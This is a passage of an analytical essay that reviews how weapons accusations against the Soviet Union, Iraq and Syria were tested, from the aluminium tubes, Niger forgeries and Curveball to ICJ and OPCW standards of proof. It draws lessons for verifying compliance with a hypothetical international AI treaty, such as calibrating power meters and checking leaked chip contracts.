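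Some people went on defending the charge, and a presidential report repeated it in 1987. Fort Freedom's *Bee-Feces Theory Still Has No Sting*, a defence from that year that a partisan website later republished, calls Meselson's conclusion "little short of scientific fraud" in its preface and objects that he attributed all the evidence to bees. Bee faeces can't explain deaths, and harmless samples don't prove that there was no attack of any kind. But Robinson and colleagues found no case in which a medical examination or autopsy gave clear evidence of exposure to a chemical weapon. Haig had also made the much more specific claim that a particular sample contained particular toxins, and the later tests left almost no evidence for it.

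### The same precautions for AI measurements

Differences in cooling could mislead power analysts much as differences in rock misled seismologists. Suppose a data centre in a hot country has servers that draw 10 megawatts and cooling that draws another 11, or 110 percent of the server power, the top of Parshall's range. An analyst who sees 21 megawatts at the meter and assumes the bottom of that range, 30 percent, will conclude that the servers draw about 16 megawatts and overestimate the number of chips by about 60 percent.

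At a declared site, the treaty body could prevent this by having the operator run an agreed training job of known size and then agreed permitted work, while each side reads its own meter. It should repeat the test for each new type of chip. Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor did well on one Nvidia chip, but that doesn't show how it would perform on another company's. Nobody can calibrate a meter this way inside the telecoms building while the government denies that the building holds any AI chips. Inspectors could instead measure genuine telephone exchanges of similar size in the same climate and count how many look suspicious.

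To add blind controls, someone outside the analysis would mix recordings from the suspect site with recordings of known training and known permitted work, and label them only with code numbers. The controls should match the suspect recordings in hardware and season, and some should come from the accuser's own data centres. If the analysts flag many of the recordings of permitted work, the treaty body learns that the test is unreliable before anyone accuses a government.

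Laboratories can replicate an analysis of a power recording more easily than an analysis of a leaf sample, since each laboratory can have a perfect copy of the recording. But if the original meter was faulty, every copy will contain the same errors. The treaty body therefore needs a second meter of a different design, and laboratories that don't all use the same software.

Publishing methods and results would let outsiders find mistakes, though it could also help a cheater disguise a violation. Secrecy did harm in both of the American cases. The United States classified the constants in its yield formula. Porton Down's negative results stayed unpublished for four years, while American officials and journalists suggested that Britain was hiding proof of Soviet guilt. A treaty body could publish its calibration data, error rates and all negative results, and withhold only the details that would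 help someone evade the test.

These precautions take time to set up. The US Army did not have a test for trichothecenes that it trusted until October 1982, 13 months after Haig's speech. An AI treaty body may have only days to judge a suspected training run, so it would need its laboratories, control recordings and calibrated meters in place before the first accusation.

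## How the claims about Iraq's weapons were tested

Haig accused the Soviet Union before a second laboratory had checked the evidence. In Iraq, inspectors had more than three months to test Western governments' claims before a US-led coalition invaded in March 2003, and they reached the correct conclusion about the nuclear claims.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council prohibited Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Inspectors left in 1998, after Saddam Hussein stopped their work. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned the following month. The IAEA looked for nuclear weapons work, and a UN commission called UNMOVIC looked for the other banned weapons.

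After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* compares the group's findings with the earlier claims. President George W. Bush set up the commission in 2004 under the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb. The Arms Control Association reported that the commission told Bush the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments".

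### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the United States learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy, each 900 mm long and 81 mm in diameter, with walls 3.3 mm thick. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, inside a tube called a rotor, which must be strong enough to withstand very high speeds. Strong aluminium tubes also make good casings for small artillery rockets. UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing the tubes for either purpose, but only centrifuges would have meant it was working on a nuclear bomb.

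The CIA soon concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. In April 2001 it told officials that they had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program", and it later said that they matched a 1950s design by the engineer Gernot Zippe. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that the tubes did not match Zippe's design. Their inner diameter was close to his, but their walls were more than three times as thick as in any of his designs, and the tubes were more than twice as long.

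The Department of Energy, which has the US government's main nuclear expertise, disagreed with the CIA the next day. Within a month its analysts had found that the tubes better matched those in the Nasser 81, an 81 mm rocket Iraq had built for years from tubes of the same alloy, diameter and wall thickness. Iraq had declared this to the IAEA in 1996. Its stock of such tubes had fallen from 160,000 in 1989 to 66,737 in 1996, so a new order was not surprising.

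The CIA took confidence from the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose rocket experts thought it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rockets. They considered the walls too thick and the tolerances (the permitted deviations in dimensions) needlessly tight. But the WMD Commission found that the centre's two main rocket analysts had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81 or the tolerances of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. A CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications, but the agency refused in September 2002, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

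Tests did not settle the argument about the tubes. A CIA contractor spun one at 60,000 revolutions a minute. In January 2003 further tests seemed to show that the tubes were too weak for a centrifuge. The CIA questioned the method, and the contractors sent a correction. The CIA then concluded that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions a minute, but the Department of Energy didn't accept the correction. The estimate cited the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that Iraq gave the purchase high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a tube with looser tolerances.

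All the agencies agreed that Iraq could make centrifuges from the tubes, and the CIA stressed this agreement to policymakers. The tubes' suitability was very weak evidence that they were meant for centrifuges, because tubes for the Nasser rocket would have been suitable too. Its likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1. The tubes' exact match with the rocket was far more informative, because a centrifuge designer would have had no reason to choose those dimensions except as a disguise. The CIA and the army centre decided that it was a disguise and called the rockets a "cover story".

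The October estimate recorded two dissents on the tubes, from the Department of Energy and from the State Department's intelligence bureau. The Department of Energy weakened its dissent by agreeing, partly because of reports about uranium from Africa, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme anyway. Only the State Department's bureau rejected that conclusion. The public heard much less about the disagreement. The Center for Public Integrity's *Key False Statements* quotes Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, saying on television in September 2002 that the tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear weapons programmes.

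The IAEA investigated the rockets as well as the centrifuges. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, described the investigation in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, a statement to the Security Council on 7 March 2003. Iraq handed over design documents, purchase records, minutes of committee meetings and samples, and inspectors compared these with what Iraqi staff told them in interviews.

The tight tolerances had been one of the better arguments that the tubes were for centrifuges, since it was hard to see why a simple rocket needed them. The records showed that before 1987, Iraqi engineers had set the tolerances by measuring a few imported rockets. Their copies worked badly, the project made little progress, and each committee that reviewed it changed the specifications again. A team of international experts in centrifuge manufacturing thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have managed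 the redesign needed to use the tubes for enrichment. The IAEA concluded that the purchases were "not likely" to have been for centrifuges, and said it would keep investigating.

Iraq had declared its use of these tubes five years before anyone accused it of buying them for centrifuges. Although a government can forge minutes, a record made before an accusation is much harder to dismiss as a response to it.

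After the war, the Iraq Survey Group also concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, though some details were puzzling. Just before the war, Iraq had accepted lower-quality, home-made tubes for the same rockets, so it was unclear why it had asked foreign suppliers for such precise ones. The group attributed this to bureaucracy and fear. Engineers under pressure to fix an inaccurate rocket had tightened the specifications in the hope that this would help, or at least look like progress. Real organisations do things like this, and a treaty body that rejected every explanation with puzzling details would clear very few of the states it investigated.

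### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports of a deal in which Niger would sell Iraq up to 500 tons a year of yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore. One contained what the service called the "verbatim text" of the agreement. Analysts could already have noticed that the reports gave 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday, when it was a Friday. Two of the seven officials named had not held the posts the reports gave them, but they were too junior for most analysts to notice the error.

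In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger to look into a report that the country had contracted to sell uranium to Iraq. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no such contract, but that in 1999 a businessman had urged him to meet an Iraqi delegation about "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the State Department's analysts thought Wilson's findings supported their view that a sale was unlikely, while most other analysts thought they made the original claim more credible.

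The documents behind the uranium story surfaced in October 2002, when an Italian journalist gave copies to the US embassy in Rome. The journalist's source wanted 15,000 euros for them. A State Department analyst became suspicious almost immediately. One of the accompanying papers described a joint military campaign by Iraq and Iran, among others, against the major world powers, and carried the same stamp as the uranium papers. The CIA's copy ended up in a vault. The agency's nuclear analysts did not get one until January 2003, because they thought they already had the text.

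In October 2002 the CIA persuaded the White House to drop the uranium claim from a speech by the president. The agency pointed out that one of the two mines was flooded, that French authorities controlled the other, and that Iraq already had a large stock of uranium oxide. On 28 January 2003, Bush nevertheless told Congress that the British government had learned of recent Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. Nobody in the intelligence agencies had asked the White House to remove the sentence.

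The IAEA had requested the evidence on 6 January, after the State Department mentioned Niger in a public fact sheet. It received the documents on 4 February with a written warning from the US government that it could not confirm the reports and had "questions regarding some specific claims", although it was still concerned about what Iraq might have been doing. A week earlier, the president had repeated the claim to Congress without this warning.

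Inspectors exposed the forgery through routine checks. They obtained genuine letters from several parts of Niger's government and compared them with the suspect papers for format, contents and signatures. The WMD Commission lists some of the differences, including a faulty letterhead, forged signatures and wrong titles for officials. The agreement also cited an outdated legal provision. Inspectors questioned the governments of Niger and Iraq. Iraq said one of its officials had toured African countries in February 1999, and thought the trip might have started the story. Outside experts agreed that the documents were not authentic, and the IAEA told the US mission in Vienna so on 3 March, 27 days after receiving them.

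In November 2002, French officials told the Americans that they also believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. On 4 March 2003, Washington learned that the French had based their initial assessment on the same forged documents the Americans were relying on, so it did not independently confirm the American view.

The agencies also followed up another lead in the story badly. In November 2002, a US Navy report said that uranium from Niger was in a warehouse in Benin, ready for shipment to Iraq. It gave telephone numbers for a businessman who was willing to talk, but nobody contacted him. An American officer visited the warehouse in December and saw what looked like bales of cotton. Nobody used a radiation detector, so the visit couldn't rule out uranium behind the bales. The officer's findings did not appear until February.

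Even so, the forgery did not prove that Iraq had never looked for uranium in Africa. ElBaradei said only that "these specific allegations" were unfounded, and promised to follow up any further evidence. An official British review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004 that the government's claim had been well founded, because it rested on other intelligence about the 1999 visit. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It found one offer of uranium, from a Ugandan businessman, which Iraq's embassy in Nairobi had turned down. The two conclusions are compatible, since Butler examined whether the intelligence at the time supported the claim, while the Survey Group investigated what Iraq had done.

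### A source called Curveball

The agencies' claims about biological weapons relied almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom the Americans codenamed Curveball. He told German intelligence that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile laboratories that could evade inspectors. The US Defense Department's human intelligence branch circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

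The branch never tried to find out whether Curveball was telling the truth. It regarded itself as a "conduit" and left the question to the analysts, who could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible. They called him "credible" in the October estimate. The WMD Commission thinks they meant plausible, but most readers would have understood "credible" to mean trustworthy.

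The Americans could not question Curveball, because the foreign intelligence service said that he refused to speak to them and, on some occasions, that he knew no English. One American official did meet him in May 2000, when he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English. The official was looking for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one, but the result was inconclusive.

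In 2001, satellite images contradicted part of his story by showing a wall across the route that the mobile laboratories supposedly took in and out of one site. Analysts set this evidence aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone studying satellite images.

The estimate attributed the claim to several sources, but the three besides Curveball had supplied only one report each. One of them later withdrew his account. Another, introduced by an Iraqi exile group, was a known fabricator. The Defense Department had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but had not recalled his report, and analysts were using it again by July. US contractors confirmed that Curveball's design would work, but this showed only that he knew some engineering. Other intelligence confirmed that certain buildings stood where he said they did, but a CIA officer objected that this proved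 only that he had been there.

In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign intelligence service told a senior CIA official over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. He added that his service would deny this if anyone asked. CIA officers argued about Curveball's reliability in December, and the analyst who knew the reports best won the argument. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had not heard about these doubts when he presented the mobile laboratories to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. CIA officials later gave conflicting accounts of who had warned whom. The WMD Commission noted that officers softened their criticism when they put it in writing, and that it became milder as it moved up the hierarchy.

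UNMOVIC's inspectors found no evidence of mobile laboratories, but a search for vehicles is never complete because they can move. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's head, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that he needed more staff to monitor ground transport, and that Iraq should help develop a credible way of checking it at random (United Nations, 2003).

Curveball's story collapsed after the war, when investigators could check his biography. He had described a secret programme that his office began in 1995, but the office had fired him that year. He claimed to have been present in 1998 at an accident that killed twelve people, but travel records showed he was not in Iraq at the time. The supposed designers of the laboratories didn't know who he was. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall. The agency suspected he had invented the story to gain asylum, and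 in May it withdrew his reports.

In 2003 Curveball looked at photographs of two trailers that coalition forces had captured, and said that some parts were similar to those in the laboratories he had described. This was not independent evidence for his account, because both came from him. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers almost certainly produced hydrogen.

### Chemical weapons and missiles

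The October estimate put Iraq's chemical weapons at 100 to 500 tonnes and judged that Iraq had added much of this in the past year. Analysts based the total largely on gaps in Iraq's old accounts and on its capacity to make more. They inferred the recent increase from satellite images, taking activity around ammunition depots for shipments of chemical munitions.

Analysts did not know that the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites in 2001 and 2002. Much of the apparent increase in activity may have come from having more photographs. A later review concluded that the images probably showed ordinary military maintenance and transport. An AI treaty body could make the same mistake after a tip about a telecoms building, because extra satellite passes would produce extra pictures of delivery lorries. Its analysts should count lorries per image and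 compare that rate with the rate at similar buildings.

By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites. Its inspectors had found some empty chemical munitions and begun to destroy about 50 litres of mustard agent that Iraq had declared. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

The agencies were right about missiles. Iraq had declared the Al Samoud 2, and experts concluded that all versions could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. On 21 February, UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and by 7 March Iraq had destroyed 34 of them under supervision. Inspectors had identified a violation and begun to end it within weeks, without using force themselves. Blix thought, however, that outside pressure had probably helped them get access to sites.

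### ElBaradei's statement of 7 March

By the time ElBaradei spoke, his inspectors had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 they had never visited before. They were sampling the air every week and had analysed water, sediment and plants. In the previous three weeks, they had driven a vehicle with radiation detectors about 2,000 kilometres and gained access to more than 75 facilities. The interviews were weaker evidence. Iraqi staff had at first insisted on taping them, and in the previous ten days the IAEA had managed only two without an escort or a tape.

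Inspectors had also checked Iraq's purchases of strong magnets, which some centrifuges need. They traced earlier purchases to electricity meters, field telephones and missile guidance systems, among other uses. Specialists examined the twelve magnet designs Iraq had declared and confirmed that none would work directly in a centrifuge bearing.

ElBaradei concluded that inspectors had "to date found no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The words "plausible indication" extended the finding to weaker signs, such as the tubes, that had first aroused suspicion. "To date" left open the possibility that inspectors would later discover a programme, and he added that every verification process involves some uncertainty, especially with a country that had Iraq's record.

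He also varied his confidence with the strength of each test. He called the Niger documents "not authentic", which could be established by comparing them with genuine letters. He said only that the tubes were "not likely" to be for centrifuges, because their purpose depended on what Iraq had intended. He was still reviewing the magnets, and he reported no sign of nuclear work at the suspicious new buildings seen by satellite. Stating each finding separately let anyone who disagreed see which one to challenge.

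Ifft argues that international bodies that can be a "witness for the prosecution" must sometimes be a witness for the defence, if they find no evidence of an alleged breach. ElBaradei did this for Iraq, but he did not certify that it had complied.

### Why the agencies were wrong

Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme once before. In November 1990, US agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been working on several methods of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. Iraq belonged to the non-proliferation treaty at the time, and IAEA inspectors had regularly visited its declared sites without discovering the programme.

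The biological programme stayed hidden longer. In 1995, UN inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium in 1988 than its civilian industry could use. Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected that August. Iraq then admitted that before the Gulf War it had produced about 30,000 litres of biological agents and filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

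Missed violations on this scale gave analysts good reason to be suspicious. The WMD Commission does not blame them for this, but it does blame them for becoming so suspicious that they wanted proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and for treating contrary evidence as a sign of deception. A CIA memorandum noted that UN inspectors had searched for the mobile laboratories for years without finding them, and concluded that the laboratories were "well hidden".

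Skilful concealment makes an empty search weaker evidence that Iraq had no weapons, but an empty search still can't raise the probability that it had them. Suppose a search would find nothing 80 percent of the time if Iraq was hiding weapons, and every time if it wasn't. Each empty search then multiplies the odds that it was hiding weapons by 0.8. An analyst who began 70 percent confident that Iraq was hiding weapons should be down to about 20 percent after ten independent empty searches. If 99 percent of searches would miss hidden weapons, ten empty searches would lower the probability only to about 68 percent.

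Saddam's behaviour helped mislead the analysts. The Iraq Survey Group thought he wanted the UN to lift its sanctions but also to look strong at home and to his neighbours. He therefore gave up the weapons while obstructing the inspectors and spreading confusion about what he had. Only a handful of advisers knew about some of his decisions. An innocent government can have reasons for behaving like a guilty one, and the analysts did not seriously consider what Saddam's might be.

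The analysts' conclusions also rested on one another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had begun to think Iraq had little of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The commission calls this "layering". If three judgments each have an 80 percent chance of being right provided that the previous one is right, the chance that all three are right is 51 percent. The October estimate repeated earlier conclusions without the doubts about them.

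Some written doubts were easy to miss. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the claims about African uranium were "highly dubious". According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, a formatting change moved this sentence into a box about the aluminium tubes, some 60 pages from the passage it disputed. The committee also found that the phrase "vigorously trying to procure uranium" overstated what the agencies knew.

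Whether politics played a part is still disputed. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analyst's judgment. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) was unconvinced, and wrote that without the whole truth nobody could say whether the White House had pushed the agencies too hard. One detail in the commission's own report supports this doubt. A Department of Energy analyst denied any pressure, but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

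A later Senate report found that politicians' public claims about weapons had largely matched the faulty intelligence, but their claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda had not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*. In Britain, Butler found no deliberate distortion, but he criticised the government's public dossier for not making clear how limited the intelligence was. He also thought that analysts had overreacted to earlier mistakes.

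### Checking what a government hands over

An AI treaty body would depend on its members for much of its evidence, since even MIRI's detailed draft gives it no intelligence service of its own. Suppose one government hands over a leaked contract to deliver 5,000 AI chips to the telecoms building.

The treaty body should insist on a copy of the contract itself, so that investigators can compare it with genuine ones from the same company. The CIA's analysts had what they believed was the full text of the Niger agreement and saw no need for the document, but its stamp, letterhead and signatures revealed the forgery. Examining the document may work less well now than it did in 2003, because a forger can ask a language model to check the weekdays, job titles and legal references. Records that the forger doesn't control are harder to fake, so investigators should also ask the chip maker whether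 it ever made chips with those serial numbers, and the freight company whether it delivered them.

If the evidence comes from a person, someone from the treaty body should meet that source. Where that is too dangerous, the accusing government should at least disclose whether its own officers have met the source, how many of its reports come from the same person, and whether anyone has expressed doubts. Investigators can also check facts that the source has no reason to prepare for. Curveball's technical descriptions survived years of scrutiny, but his employment and travel records did not support his account.

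The treaty body also needs a way to withdraw evidence. When the WMD Commission reported in 2005, US agencies still had no electronic system for tracing which reports and briefings had relied on which source. If the treaty body kept a record of these links from the start, it could find every conclusion that depended on a discredited informant.

Governments will often refuse to disclose this much, to protect their sources. Ifft suggests that they instead point inspectors to a suspicious site without explaining how they know of it. An unexplained hint is less credible, but over time inspectors would learn whose hints were worth following. He recalls that the United States promised UNMOVIC information that would incriminate Iraq and failed to deliver it, either because it shared only part of what it had or because the information didn't exist. A hint about the telecoms building might be enough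 to justify a visit, though not a finding of breach.

The inspection team should include people with expertise in the innocent use that the equipment might have. The decisive facts in the dispute over the tubes were about rockets, and the army's rocket experts had not looked them up. At the telecoms building, AI specialists could say whether the power supply and cooling would suit a training cluster, but a telephone engineer would know whether they also suit an exchange. The host government could help by producing records from before the accusation, such as a planning application that describes the equipment.

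### Why the findings did not stop the war

The invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's statement. His findings covered only nuclear weapons, but the Security Council's demands were broader. It had given Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and demanded immediate, unconditional and active cooperation. Iraq had to show that it had disarmed, and UNMOVIC still had open questions about Iraq's old chemical and biological stocks. A government could therefore accept everything ElBaradei said about the tubes and the uranium and still hold that Iraq was in breach.

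Both sides could cite Blix's report that day to support their case. He said that Iraq had become more cooperative since the end of January, but that steps taken three to four months after the resolution were not "immediate". He estimated that he needed months more, not weeks or years, to verify disarmament.

Ministers at the United Nations interpreted the same progress very differently. Powell argued that Iraq had made its limited concessions only because of the large military force nearby. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, said that inspections without an end date would not disarm Iraq unless it cooperated fully at once. Igor Ivanov, the Russian foreign minister, agreed that military pressure had helped, but concluded that disarmament was now under way and should continue. Dominique de Villepin, the French foreign minister, said that military plans should not set the timetable for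 inspections. The United States and Britain went to war without a resolution authorising the automatic use of force, which de Villepin had said France would not let pass.

The accusers had also not withdrawn the nuclear claims. On 8 March, the Pentagon's intelligence agency told the defence secretary that the IAEA was dismissing the uranium story largely because of one set of unverified documents. The Pentagon's agency pointed to other intelligence, including the report about the warehouse in Benin. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that the CIA accepted the IAEA's verdict on the documents four days after ElBaradei spoke. But the CIA paper that accepted it, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), repeats the earlier concern that Iraq might have sought uranium in secret. The CIA did not decide until June that it no longer had enough evidence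 to believe this, and it did not send the memorandum saying so to anyone outside the agency.

An AI treaty could require an accuser to respond within a few days to each technical finding that contradicts its claims, and to state publicly which claims it still maintains. The accuser might still act alone, as MIRI's draft would allow on "credible evidence". But in March 2003 such a rule would have required Washington to explain what remained of its nuclear case without the claims about the tubes and the uranium.

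## Standards and burdens of proof

By 2003 the Security Council had required Iraq to show that it had disarmed, but it had never decided how much proof would be enough. An AI treaty would have to settle both the burden and the standard of proof in advance.

### Four standards

International bodies commonly use four standards of proof, the weakest of which is "reasonable grounds to believe." It requires enough reliable evidence for a sensible person to believe the accusation, though a full trial might disprove it. UN commissions of inquiry use this standard, as do International Criminal Court judges when they issue arrest warrants.

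Under the "balance of probabilities" standard, the accuser wins if the accusation is more likely true than false. Courts in English-speaking countries decide most civil cases this way. The "clear and convincing" standard requires noticeably stronger evidence. The commission that judged claims from the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia applied it before holding either state responsible for serious violations, but accepted less rigorous proof of how much the damage had cost. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, requires "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges.

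Only the balance of probabilities has an obvious numerical value, just over 50 percent. The order of the standards is also less clear than it seems, since someone who reasonably believes that a state cheated presumably thinks it more likely than not, which is the test for the balance of probabilities.

Within a few years, investigators of chemical attacks in Syria used several different sets of terms for the strength of their evidence. The OPCW (2020) reports that its Fact-Finding Mission, which determined whether chemical weapons were used but not who used them, found that sarin was "very likely" used in Ltamenah on 24 March 2017 and "more than likely" used there on 30 March. A joint UN-OPCW body graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient. According to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this body rated its evidence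 on a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun "sufficient", the lowest grade, but still said it was "confident" that Syria was responsible. Treaty drafters who choose a standard should therefore define it, ideally with a worked example.

### What the International Court of Justice has required

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain argued, among other things, that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. In 1949 the ICJ found that a charge this grave required more certainty than the British evidence provided.

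Britain also argued that Albania must at least have known about the mines. Britain could not obtain direct evidence of this, because it would have been on Albanian territory. The Court refused to shift the burden of proof to Albania merely because the mines lay in its waters. But it let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts who visited the coast concluded that ordinary lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

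Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence. The Court ruled that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty but still took account of the mines. A treaty body would face much the same problem if a state hacked into the telecoms building to count the chips inside.

In 2007 the ICJ ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia was responsible for genocide. It required fully conclusive evidence both that the crime had taken place and that Serbia was responsible for it. The Court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, but that Bosnia had not proved they were acting on Serbia's instructions or under its control. For the separate charge that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, the Court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.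 It found Serbia in breach because its government had influence over those forces and must have been aware of the serious risk that they would commit genocide.

Albania and Serbia were both cleared of the most serious charge but found responsible on a lesser one that was easier to prove. The drafters of an AI treaty could plan for this. To prove that a government ordered a secret training run, an accuser might need its internal orders. To prove that the government failed to register a data centre, or failed to stop a tenant from running one, the accuser mainly needs to find the data centre.

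### How the OPCW's team tested rival explanations

In 2019 the OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which it defines as reliable information that would let "an ordinarily prudent person" reasonably believe that somebody was involved. In its first report, the team calls this standard consistent with those used in criminal prosecutions. That is true of the decision to arrest or charge a suspect, but the International Criminal Court can convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. The team also stresses that it cannot make final findings of non-compliance and leaves those to the OPCW's member states.

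The first report covers three attacks on Ltamenah within one week in March 2017. Before reaching any conclusion, the team set out four scenarios:

- somebody brought chemical weapons to the site and used them there;
- an aircraft dropped them;
- somebody launched or spread them in another way;
- there was no chemical attack, and somebody contaminated the site of a conventional one to blame the other side.

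For each scenario, the team considered whether a chain of command or a rogue unit might have been responsible. It then compared the scenarios with six kinds of evidence: the fighting and weather that day, the munition and its impact, flight paths, symptoms, the remnants and their origin, and chemical analysis. This helps because different scenarios would leave different evidence. For example, sarin from a bomb might look identical in a laboratory to sarin that somebody poured on the ground afterwards, but flight paths could help distinguish them because only the bomb would require an aircraft overhead.

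The chemistry still counted heavily against the idea that rebels had made their own sarin. Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017* explains that the earlier joint body had found an impurity, phosphorus hexafluoride, both in samples from Khan Shaykhun and in a sarin ingredient from Syria's old stockpile. Syria's production method creates this impurity. The team found a strong match between the stockpile and remnants from Ltamenah. The chemistry did not count against the idea that rebels had stolen Syria's sarin, but the team could cite Syrian officials, who had repeatedly insisted that the stockpile was under their full control at all times.

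The team attributed all three attacks to the Syrian air force and called its conclusions the only ones it could reasonably reach, which sounds like a stronger standard than "reasonable grounds". It thought such attacks required orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it did not have enough evidence to identify the specific chain of command.

The team's fifth report (OPCW, 2026) covers a chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. This time the team considered two ways the attack could have been staged. In one, somebody released a real chemical and planted a gas cylinder from an earlier attack, so the victims' symptoms were genuine. In the other, the cylinder was empty and the victims were acting. The team used outside experts who had never worked on the case, had more than 40,000 possible trajectories of the cylinder simulated, and had the corrosion inside the cylinder,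 its paint and its brass valve chemically analysed. It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinder. Syria had objected that a chemical attack on an open valley would be militarily futile, but the cylinder had hit a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital.

### Objections from Syria and Russia

CNBC Africa's *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack* reports that both governments called the team illegal. Russia had ended the joint UN-OPCW body in 2017 by vetoing its renewal, and it did not accept that OPCW members could create a replacement without the Security Council. Supporters can point out that more than two thirds of the votes at the OPCW's conference of member states were in favour. The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex also already required investigators to report any information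 that might identify the origin of a weapon. This dispute is about who may investigate, and its outcome would not change the chemical match.

The argument over staging was most bitter about Douma, where chlorine killed 43 people in April 2018. Syria and Russia said that rebels and rescue workers had staged the attack with Western help. According to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*, Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, told the Security Council that the evidence had "refuted all other alleged scenarios". The team's coordinator, Santiago Oñate, said it had ruled them out because no evidence supported them. That is a different claim, because refuting a scenario requires evidence that contradicts it. A lack of evidence for staging proves little if investigators had no good chance of finding any, and Syria had kept the team out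 of the country.

Bangkok Post notes that leaks from two former employees cast doubt on the OPCW's earlier findings about Douma. According to one leaked engineering assessment, the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The OPCW replied that its later investigators had considered a range of scenarios and still held the Syrian air force responsible. That may well be a sufficient answer. But a treaty body should assume that serious internal disagreements will leak, and the OPCW's answer would have been more persuasive if it had published the dissent with its reasons for rejecting it.

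After Syria's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in, and in May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions. According to the United Nations (2026), these included the same type of aerial bomb that the team had identified at Ltamenah. The bombs make it much harder to argue that Syria had given up the weapon it was accused of using, though they don't show who flew the aircraft. Russia did not change its position. United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that Russia responded in June 2026 that the OPCW was rushing to assign blame and had compromised itself long ago.

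### Why "unaccounted for" became "hidden"

Investigators carried the burden of proof in Syria, but the Security Council placed it on the accused state in Iraq. Resolution 687, which set the terms for the end of the Gulf War in 1991, required Iraq to declare its banned weapons within 15 days and let inspectors supervise their destruction. Sanctions would remain until the Council agreed that Iraq had done so. In November 2002, the Council adopted Resolution 1441, which required a complete new declaration within 30 days. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would count as a further material breach. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages, which contained little new evidence.

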